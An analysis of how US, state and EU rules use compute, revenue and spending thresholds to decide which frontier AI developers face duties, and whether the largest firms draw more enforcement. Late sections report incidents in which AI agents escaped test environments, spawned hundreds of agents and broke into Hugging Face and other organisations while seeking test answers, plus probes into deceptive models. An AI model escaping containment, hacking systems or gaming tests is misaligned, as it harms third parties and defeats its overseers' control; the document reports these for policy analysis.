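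The bill's fines of up to $1 million per violation per day are hard to compare with state fines. The Future of Privacy Forum, writing about similar wording in the June draft, suggests that the federal limit may be less strict than state law, which doesn't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. But for a single violation lasting a month, the federal maximum would be about $30 million, compared with $1 million in California unless a court counted each day separately. The federal fine would also apply to frontier developers of every size.

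The bill tells the Under Secretary to set thresholds that cover developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude others. The Under Secretary could raise a threshold to exclude developers, but could not lower one to include more. An increase would not take effect for at least 180 days.

### What changed between June and July

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that Obernolte and Trahan released the 269-page draft on 4 June, then split it into 11 bills because as many as eight House committees would otherwise have had to consider it.

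The draft defined a frontier developer as a company with more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year and a model above 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue counted as a large frontier developer, as in the states. The draft had no spending test and no third tier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, every large developer would have had to hire a licensed outside organisation to audit its compliance and the adequacy of its framework.

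Four hypothetical developers show how much this matters. Each has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and each developer's annual revenue has stayed constant for three years.

| Developer | California's SB 53 | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A**: no revenue, $2 billion in AI spending over three years | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| **B**: $40 million a year in revenue, $1.5 billion in AI spending | Frontier developer | Not covered | Large |
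| **C**: $2 billion a year in revenue, $600 million in AI spending | Large | Large | Frontier developer |
| **D**: $10 billion a year in revenue, $25 billion in AI spending | Large | Large | Very large |

The July bill covers more companies than the June draft but applies the most demanding duty to fewer. It would cover A and B, which trained enormous models but would have had no duties under the June draft because they sold very little. Only D would now need a licensed assessor, a requirement the June draft would also have applied to C.

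B and C change places because the FRONTIER Act uses what a company puts into AI, while California uses what it earns. If the aim is to follow the companies most likely to produce something new and dangerous, B seems the better one to watch. If the aim is to avoid imposing costs on a company that can't afford them, C can more easily pay for a compliance department. Obernolte treated the two aims as one when he said the bill focuses on "the largest developers and most advanced models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

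A separate House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, combines the tests differently. It covers a system if training it cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Revenue from a company's other businesses, such as oil or advertising, would therefore not count. But a new model has no earnings from the year before, so the test could miss it during its first months on the market, when people know least about what it can do. The test would also leave out a model that the company used only internally.

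### Which thresholds would survive?

State and federal size thresholds differ, so it matters whether a federal law would displace, or "preempt", the state ones. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law aimed specifically at AI model development. The July bill's preemption has no time limit but covers only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says this change won over the advocacy group Public Knowledge.

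The bill would bar states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. Courts might disagree about what "new" means, but the sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If courts accepted that reading, developer C in the table would benefit, because California could no longer make it publish a safety framework and the federal law wouldn't require one either.

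The bar on state laws also applies more widely than the federal duties. It protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, including developers whose models fall well below 10^26 operations. For example, a state could not require a small company with a specialised biology model to disclose its tests for catastrophic risk, even though the company would have no duties under the federal bill. States could still pass laws protecting minors and regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, as long as they didn't impose duties on developers about how they train, test or release models.

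This part of the bill may not last. On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised version that would make federal law a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet out. With a floor, a company could be an ordinary frontier developer under federal law and a large one under California law, and would have to follow the stricter rule on each point. Someone would also have to decide which law is "more protective" when one covers more companies and the other imposes stricter requirements on each.

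In September, with the original bill still in committee, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the parts of the package might be ready for a floor vote in December. By 1 December, the partnership behind the bill looked less secure. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Besides the federal floor, the new version would require more incident reporting, as well as disclosures and audits when companies use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement.

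Unless this bill passes within weeks, it will lapse when the current Congress ends, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. Until Congress passes a law, American developers have to plan around the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws.

### Relief for smaller firms in Europe

Under the EU's AI Act, company size plays almost no part in deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. A start-up whose model passes 10^25 FLOP of training compute has the same basic duties as Google. The Act considers size only afterwards, as a reason to make compliance easier or fines lower for smaller companies.

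The Act already gave several concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which EU law defines as companies with fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. For example, they can use a simplified form for the technical documentation of high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, extended some of these concessions to "small mid-caps", which are companies too large to be SMEs but with fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million.

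For many violations, the maximum fine under the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for smaller ones. For a firm with €20 million in turnover, this lowers the maximum from €15 million to €600,000. But the Act's 2024 text put this rule in the article on fines from national authorities, not in the separate article that lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models.

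Small providers of general-purpose models get vaguer help. The Act's preamble says they should have simplified ways to comply, and reporting commitments under the industry code of practice are supposed to reflect each participant's size and capacity. Neither provision removes the duties that come with systemic risk. A European laboratory with 40 employees and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has all of those duties. In California, the same laboratory would have no duties under SB 53, because its model took a fifth of the compute needed for the laboratory to count as a frontier developer.

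## Which developers does each rule miss?

The 40-person laboratory falls outside California's law because its model took too little compute to train. Other developers fall outside a law because of their finances or how they built their models. Applying five tests to six cases shows where each test fails.

The first two tests are the EU AI Act's presumption at 10^25 FLOP and the FRONTIER Act's three-tier structure. The third is the two-step test in California, New York and Illinois, whose definitions Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls materially identical. The fourth, Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), covers a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research last year or plans to this year. The fifth comes from the EU's law on online services, the Digital Services Act, which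 adds duties for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The compute figures for named models are Epoch AI's estimates, which stop around mid-2025. The results are worked out as if the FRONTIER Act had been law throughout 2026. "Basic" means the duties that apply to every frontier developer, and "large" means the heavier set of duties.

| Developer | EU, 10^25 FLOP | State laws | FRONTIER Act | $1 billion in AI spending | EU, 45 million users |
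|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe Superintelligence**: no revenue; a model above 10^26 (assumed) | Only if it means to offer a model in the EU | Basic | Basic | Probably, by 2027 | No |
| **Mid-range developer**: 5 × 10^25 FLOP; $1 billion in revenue, $1.5 billion in AI spending a year and 50 million EU users (all assumed) | Yes | None | None | Yes | Yes, if its chatbot counts as a platform or search engine |
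| **Distiller**: 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, $20 million in revenue and $50 million in AI spending a year (all assumed) | No | None | None | No | No |
| **Aramco**: 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, vast oil revenue | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | None | None | Unknown | No |
| **Fast grower**: 2 × 10^26 FLOP; revenue of $300 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 (all assumed) | Yes | Basic in 2026, large from January 2027 | Large from March 2026 | Yes, from January 2026 | No (assumed) |
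| **Alibaba**: open-weight model, 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | No | None | None | Probably (spending assumed) | Not for downloads |

### Laboratories that sell nothing

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Fortune (2025) reported in February 2025 that SSI had no revenue. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that in July 2026 SSI had no revenue or product and was valued at $32 billion. Nvidia had just invested in SSI, which said the investment would let it multiply its compute tenfold within a year.

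Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts SSI's total funding at $7 billion, about $5 billion of it from Nvidia. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's figure of $8 billion. FutureSearch's breakdown also adds up to about $8 billion, with $1 billion raised in 2024, about $2 billion in 2025 and $5 billion in 2026.

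That is the amount SSI has raised. Its spending and training compute aren't public, so counting it as a frontier developer is an assumption. It could certainly afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and Anthropic's comments suggest that this cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At that price, 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $100 million.

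Under the FRONTIER Act, SSI would stay in the basic tier no matter how much it spent. The House bill text requires a large frontier developer to have both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over the past 36 months. A laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would pass the spending test for the very large tier but still have only basic duties.

Those duties require almost nothing of a laboratory that doesn't share its models. SSI would not have to produce a transparency report until it made a model available to a third party. The bill's rules on internal use matter most for such a company, but they apply only to large developers.

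SSI would also stay off the bill's register, where private companies in the large tier must name every owner of 5% or more. At a $32 billion valuation, $5 billion would buy Nvidia roughly 15% of SSI.

The bill doesn't define "gross revenues", which could change this result. If the term included interest, $1 billion in the bank at an assumed 4% would earn $120 million over three years, and SSI would count as large. But companies other than banks normally report interest separately from revenue, so SSI would have a good argument against this reading.

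The state laws put SSI in the basic tier too, unless an investor with enough revenue controls it. A 15% stake is unlikely to amount to control. The EU's test applies regardless of revenue, but only if the company puts a model on the EU market. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is on the market once it is first made available there, including as a download. Internal use also counts if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that SSI used purely for research would not count.

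The $1 billion spending trigger works best for SSI. Before Nvidia's investment, SSI had raised a total of about $3 billion, so it may never have spent $1 billion in a year. A tenfold expansion would probably take it past that threshold. Because the trigger includes planned spending, officials could apply it without waiting for a year of accounts.

SSI belongs to a growing class of independent research laboratories called "neolabs". The Economist, cited by Singh, counted 29 founded over two years, which together had raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. But the average neolab had raised about $800 million, and most have probably not spent $1 billion, so the bill would leave them in the basic tier even without a revenue test. For now, the revenue test may change the result for SSI and very few others.

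It could also stop mattering for SSI quite soon. An investor said in August that the company's first model was about to launch, according to Globes. If SSI sold $10 million of access a month, its revenue would pass $50 million in the sixth month. California would still treat it as a small developer, since $120 million a year is far below the state's $500 million threshold.

### Between the European and American thresholds

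Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of the models on its list, and 23 of them lie between the two thresholds. This fits the finding in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* that the EU regime covers more models than any current state law.

Three of the 23 models, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 4 Behemoth, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP each. Meta was still training Behemoth when Epoch AI made its estimate. The three developers are large companies that may well have passed 10^26 FLOP with other models. If so, the American laws cover the companies, but many of the duties apply only to frontier models. If Epoch AI's speculative figures for Anthropic are right, California's current law would require a transparency report for a model like Opus 4 but not for one like Sonnet 4.

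The mid-range developer, with $1 billion in revenue and a best model that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, has no duties under the state laws or the FRONTIER Act, because company size would matter under either only above 10^26 FLOP. The spending trigger easily covers this developer. The Digital Services Act may cover it too, since that law's threshold is based on users rather than compute, but its duties mainly concern the content that people find and share online. They are a poor substitute for testing whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

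This gap matters today, at least for companies just behind the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, from the French developer Mistral, was trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the EU threshold and about a fifth of the American one.

Outsiders often can't tell which developers are in the gap. New York's original RAISE Act used the same 10^26 threshold, and the law firm Alston & Bird listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta as covered. But Epoch AI's highest compute estimate for a Meta model is about half the threshold. The firm's list also doesn't mention xAI, whose Grok 3 is the clearest case of a model above the threshold.

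The EU rule seems to cover too much in Aramco's case. The oil company's Metabrain model took about a fortieth of Grok 3's compute, but its estimated total is still just above the EU threshold of 10^25. The American approaches don't cover Aramco despite its enormous revenue, which seems better for a modest model. The EU's broader coverage has little practical effect so far. Epoch AI's estimate is imprecise enough that the true figure could be below the threshold, Aramco could contest the presumption, and the EU's grace period for older models runs until August 2027.

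Other rich companies build on small models that someone else trained. thezvi notes with some surprise in *AI #190* that Microsoft-Decision-1 is based on Qwen 3.5-9B, one of Alibaba's small models. Microsoft's revenue would not make that product a frontier model under any of the American laws.

If Aramco trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, California would immediately classify it as a large developer, because all its oil revenue counts. The FRONTIER Act would not do so until Aramco's AI spending over three years reached $1 billion.

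### A small model with a large teacher

All five tests miss the distiller, a small company that trains its model partly on another company's model output. Suppose the small company trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. A teacher model with 200 billion parameters generates one trillion of those tokens, which takes another 4 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the EU threshold, because it excludes the compute used to train the teacher, even if that was 10^26 FLOP.

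The answer could depend on how the small model is made. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) count the compute behind any existing weights that a developer builds into a new model. If the teacher's developer cut down the large model and reused its weights, the full 10^26 would count. If it trained a new model on the teacher's text, only the part of the teacher's compute used to generate that text would count, although the two small models might be equally capable.

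Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reads the guidelines more strictly on a different point. It says officials count the original model's compute toward a distilled model's total when deciding whether the distilled model is general-purpose, for which the Commission uses a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. If the Commission also did this at the 10^25 threshold, the distiller would have the full set of systemic-risk duties.

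California's definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, includes the original training run and the developer's later changes to the model, but does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model. Casper and colleagues would count that compute, which would raise the distiller's total from 2.2 × 10^24 to just over 10^26 FLOP. The total for a student who spent a weekend training a tiny model on a few thousand of the teacher's answers would also rise to just over 10^26.

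A minimum cost, such as the $5 million in New York's original act, could exempt the student model. At the rough price implied by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the distiller's whole training run would cost about $2 million, so the act would not have covered this model even if it had covered the developer.

Small models like o3-mini show that the gap is real, but it matters less when the company distilling a model already has duties for the larger teacher model. An independent distiller has no duties unless an official designates its model in the EU or, if Congress passes the FRONTIER Act, issues an emergency order against the teacher.

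### Open weights from abroad

A Chinese developer can have duties in the EU even if it gives its model away, because the European Commission applies the rules to foreign companies that make models available there. Epoch AI lists four Chinese models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP: Zhipu's GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus, ByteDance's Doubao-pro and Huawei's Pangu Ultra. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which anyone can download and alter, is about a fifth below that threshold.

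By Epoch AI's estimates, all five models fall well below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the American laws miss them even if a state can regulate a company in China. The largest, GLM-4-Plus, took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just over a third of the threshold. Chinese developers have released newer models since Epoch AI made these estimates, and some may have passed 10^26.

Below the EU threshold, whether a foreign developer gets the open-source exemptions depends partly on how it makes money. According to the European Commission, a developer loses them if it charges for commercial use or for use above a certain scale, but keeps them if it only sells optional support. A Chinese developer that charges its biggest customers must therefore appoint a representative in Europe whom the AI Office can contact, while one that gives everything away may not have to.

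If a Chinese developer passed the 10^26 threshold, the American laws would formally apply. Latham & Watkins explains that the Illinois act covers frontier models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. California's law counts making a model available for copying as deployment. The FRONTIER Act would extend to companies operating in "foreign commerce". But an attorney general who won a $1 million penalty against a company with no American assets would struggle to collect it, and no order could retrieve the weights from people who had already downloaded them.

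The people who modify an open model usually have no duties either. The EU's limit is one-third of the compute used to train the original model, or about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, and training a model to ignore its safeguards usually takes far less. Even above the limit, their documentation only has to cover their changes. The American threshold is even higher.

The size-based tests don't help much with open models or foreign developers. People who run a downloaded model on their own computers aren't using a service the developer operates, so an open model could have 100 million European users without reaching the 45 million threshold. Alibaba probably spends enough to meet the $1 billion trigger, but American officials would have trouble inspecting its accounts. This gap matters now and may be the hardest to close, because a lower threshold would give more foreign developers duties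 without giving officials a better way to enforce them.

### How quickly a size test notices growth

The accounting period matters a lot for the fast-growing developer. Suppose it spent $200 million on AI in 2024, $600 million in 2025, and $1.5 billion spread evenly over 2026.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would cover the developer in January 2026, because its budget for the year was already above $1 billion. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer's 36-month total would be $925 million on 1 February and $1.05 billion on 1 March, so it would enter the large tier in March. The bill normally gives developers 90 days to prepare, so it would have to publish a safety framework by the end of May.

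California wouldn't count the company as large until January 2027, even though its 2026 revenue would pass $500 million in July. If the company released a powerful new model in August, it could omit a summary of catastrophic risk from its transparency report. Illinois's framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028.

An acquisition can remove the wait. thezvi wrote in October 2026 that Nvidia is to buy Reflection, an AI laboratory. If Reflection has trained a frontier model, it would become a large developer under California's rule as soon as Nvidia took control, because Nvidia's revenue from the previous year would count.

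A company also stays in the large tier longer under the 36-month window than under California's rule. If a developer with enough revenue spent $100 million a month on AI for a year and then stopped, it would stay in the large tier for another 27 months, until its total for the window fell below $1 billion. In California, a developer whose revenue drops to $400 million in one year stops being large the following January. The longer window makes more sense for safety, since a model can remain in use long after its developer stops spending.

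The delay in the state laws makes no difference for the leading companies. thezvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $500 million every three days. The delay would matter for a laboratory that spends years on research and then becomes popular very quickly, and SSI could be the first. If its first product earned $2 billion in 2027, California would not require a safety framework from it until January 2028.

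## Do the largest AI companies draw more scrutiny in practice?

A threshold based on last year's revenue can lag behind a company's growth, but some officials can act much sooner. An attorney general can sue a company as soon as its chatbot hurts someone, and a competition authority can open a case whenever it suspects an abuse of market power. Officials largely choose which of these cases to pursue, and they seem likely to choose the largest companies.

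### Reasons to start with the largest

Part of the argument for scrutinizing the largest companies is that a service with more users can cause more total harm. Suppose one chatbot conversation in a million goes badly wrong, and each user has 20 conversations a month. A chatbot with 150 million users would have about 3,000 bad conversations a month, and one with 100,000 users would have two. A regulator who wants to prevent as much harm as possible should start with the bigger service. This reasoning works for harms that grow with use, such as bad medical advice. It fails if the small service is far more dangerous per user, or if one person could cause a catastrophe with a model that hardly anyone uses.

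Large companies are also easier to notice. Journalists write about them, and they have more customers and employees who might complain. The EU's AI Office has set up channels for such complaints. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes one for companies that build products on another developer's model and another that lets insiders report anonymously. A developer with thousands of business customers will probably be the subject of more reports than one with ten, even if both behave equally well.

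Large companies also face bigger penalties. The AI Act's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €900 million for a developer with €30 billion in turnover. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google a similar amount, €890 million in total, under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But a company large enough to face such a fine can also afford to fight it for years. An order to change a product may matter more than the fine, because a single order to a company like OpenAI changes the service for all its users.

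Regulators have few staff, which usually favours investigating the market leaders. An office with about 40 people working on safety can cover most of the industry's output by examining a handful of companies. But a shortage of staff can also push an agency toward easy cases. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles both consumer protection and competition, took action against a small company called Workado, in a case that needed no experts on frontier models. Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but testing put the figure at 53% for general-purpose text.

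The last premise is that market power is itself a legal concern. Only a company with a dominant position can abuse one, so competition law applies to large companies by design. This is the strongest part of the argument, but it doesn't show whether safety officials also concentrate on large companies.

### Reasons to leave them alone

Large companies can lobby, and governments depend on them for technology, investment and sometimes defence. When President Trump was considering an order on testing models before release, some companies wanted a much shorter government review than the draft proposed, and the order he signed made it much shorter. Governments also defend their own companies abroad. Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says that new European cases could raise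 tensions further.

Big companies may also be less cooperative. In *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported an AI Office official's complaint that larger developers had been hesitant to share information, including the mandatory summaries of their training data, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The office could not yet enforce the rules, so the larger companies risked little by waiting.

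If lobbying and dependence matter, large companies might face many investigations but few penalties. The number of cases officials open would then be a poor measure of the pressure they apply.

### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

The clearest example of scrutiny based on size is the European Commission's decision to designate ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced the decision on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to get this status. The DSA sets its threshold for extra duties at 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

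OpenAI had reported that ChatGPT's search function averaged about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to 31 March 2026, three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. The Commission placed the games platform Roblox in the same legal tier on the same day, although Roblox had 46.6 million users, only 1.6 million above the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal.

The DSA defines a search engine partly by its ability to search, in principle, all websites. ChatGPT can do this, but it can also answer from what the model learned in training, so the Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million search users are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. They think it is unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately.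 But OpenAI must also assess risks from systems related to its search service, and they think the chat function arguably qualifies.

From January 2027, OpenAI will have to:

- assess and reduce the service's risks to minors, health, fundamental rights, elections and public security, as well as the spread of illegal content
- hire an outside auditor every year
- share data with the Commission, national authorities and approved researchers
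- offer an alternative that doesn't use profiling, if the service recommends content
- keep a public archive of any advertisements it shows

The archive will matter because OpenAI had announced a few weeks earlier that it would bring advertising in ChatGPT to Europe. The right of access to data could matter more, because researchers could ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT chooses its sources. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

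Breaking these rules can cost a company up to 6% of its annual worldwide revenue, twice the maximum for developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Commission can withdraw the designation if the service stays below 45 million users for a year.

The Commission's Henna Virkkunen justified the closer scrutiny by citing the services' "large impact on our citizens and society". The decision did not depend on ChatGPT's training compute, its dangerous capabilities or any wrongdoing. Passing the threshold did not trigger the decision automatically. OpenAI had reported about 120 million search users for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold, but the Commission took most of a year to act.

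Designation can also change who enforces the AI Act. National authorities normally supervise AI products, but The Brussels Times explains that the AI Office supervises those built into very large platforms or search engines. The office also supervises products whose maker developed the underlying model, so it was already responsible for ChatGPT. Designation would matter more for a popular platform that adds another company's model.

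Vermeulen and Lemoine think the Commission could next consider OpenAI for "gatekeeper" status under the DMA, which covers search engines but has no category for chatbots. OpenAI would have to meet a more demanding test, based partly on its market position.

### Competition cases

Competition authorities have spent more time on the companies that partner with OpenAI and Anthropic than on the two developers. In 2024 the FTC began studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The FTC's staff reported in January 2025 that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and talent, and could make switching cloud providers more expensive. The study was a fact-finding exercise and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

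Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reviewed some of the same deals under merger law. In September 2024 it dropped a review of Amazon and Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed the £70 million needed for a merger investigation, even though Anthropic was already among the world's leading developers. In March 2025 the CMA closed its review of Microsoft and OpenAI after concluding that Microsoft had strong influence over OpenAI but had not gained control.

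In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for how Google behaves. The decision covers the AI-written answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant. Google develops the models behind both, so the boundary reflects its power in search more than the power of its models.

The European Commission has also focused on how big platforms use AI to extend power they already have. InfoCom's *Στο μικροσκόπιο της Κομισιόν η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη των τεχνολογικών κολοσσών* (2025) reports a letter in which Virkkunen said officials were watching Meta's assistant in Instagram and Google's AI summaries in search. She also reminded gatekeepers to let users change default services, including built-in AI. In December 2025 the Commission opened two antitrust investigations, one into Meta's policy of excluding rival AI assistants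 from WhatsApp and one into Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' material for AI. A later decision requires Google to share search data with rivals, which can include some chatbots with search functions.

These cases support the claim that the largest companies get more scrutiny, but the companies involved are large in search, messaging and cloud computing. A company with the world's best model but no dominant product would face little risk from such cases.

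### Consumer protection

Consumer protection law applies to companies of any size, so it offers a fairer test of whether the largest draw more scrutiny. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. They included Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, but also the much smaller Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters.

That December, 42 state attorneys general sent a letter to a similar mix of companies. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* lists Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI among the recipients, along with smaller firms such as Perplexity, Character.ai and Replika. The letter cited at least six deaths in which chatbots allegedly played a part, including two teenage suicides. The officials seem to have chosen companies by the kind of product they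 offer and the harm it might do.

The lawsuits that followed were concentrated on fewer companies. Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI's developer in January 2026, but OpenAI then became the main target. Florida sued OpenAI in June. That month, PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026) reported that a group of states had subpoenaed the company in a separate investigation. Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October.

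According to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), the states' main allegations are that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, that the chatbot reinforces delusions and has helped users plan violence, and that the company misled people about its safety. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports OpenAI's reply that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

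The attorneys general mostly complain about harm to users, which helps explain why they sued the company with the best-known chatbot. But they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That demand concerns what future models might be able to do, much more than how many people use ChatGPT. The states are pursuing it through laws against misleading advertising.

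In 2026 the FTC opened a different investigation, into AI models that had broken out of tests or behaved deceptively. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents. Axios reports that the demands cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the agency plans to make senior executives testify. Two weeks earlier, an FTC spokesperson confirmed the investigation but gave no further details, according to Keith.

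Company size does not explain every target in this investigation. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that it also covers METR, a small nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. METR may know a lot about the incidents, but it has no mass-market product or dominant position.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the AI Office

The best-known of these incidents happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models in an environment meant to isolate them. An agent based on the models got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while looking for answers to the test. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the models had created more than 700 agents that worked together on the attack.

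On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The test environments had been connected to the live internet by mistake. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers three days after the disclosure.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. All recipients had to show how they followed the general rules, and developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers before the office, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

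Virkkunen has described the choice of companies in two ways. In November she told reporters in Lisbon that the safety questions had gone to "the largest companies", but TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* quotes her as saying that they went to about ten firms with the most advanced models, including Chinese ones. Both descriptions may fit the same companies. The extra questions are tied to the legal category, so capability better explains who received them.

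Virkkunen also said about 20 companies had received questions on copyright and training data. Together, her figures match the total of more than 30 firms in Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises*. Mondaq counts more than 30 in the copyright group alone. By either count, more companies received questions about missing paperwork than about dangerous models.

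On 6 November the office followed up by sending OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about the break-ins. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are getting harder to monitor. Virkkunen acknowledged that other companies had had incidents too. Borak had earlier reported one involving a model from Meta, a much larger company than Anthropic, but Virkkunen did not name Meta as a recipient of the November questions.

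It is unclear how well the office can detect problems without help. Commission officials told reporters in July that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Virkkunen later said that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Companies that disclose their accidents, or that journalists follow closely, may therefore attract more questions than equally careless ones that stay quiet.

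The office may also lack the legal power to punish what happened. The AI Act has exemptions for research, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer's duties begin with the main pretraining run, which helps the office's case, but the guidelines do not bind the courts. Bloomberg's sources suggest treating the break-ins instead as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

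Those sources expect the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies in December 2026 or January 2027. The Commission says it has only sent requests and is assessing the replies. It is also building secure facilities to test advanced models itself. An open letter from several advocacy groups, summarised by Uuk, urges the Commission to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. Four months after gaining enforcement powers, the AI Office has asked many questions but has not announced a fine or restricted a model.

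### DeepSeek, Grok and the Pentagon

Governments acted much faster against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reportedly had around 200 employees when its chatbot became popular in January 2025. Italy's data protection authority asked what the company did with personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and European law did not apply to it. On 30 January, two days after announcing its inquiry, the authority blocked DeepSeek from processing Italian users' data. In February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea while it dealt with the privacy regulator's concerns, and resumed them in April.

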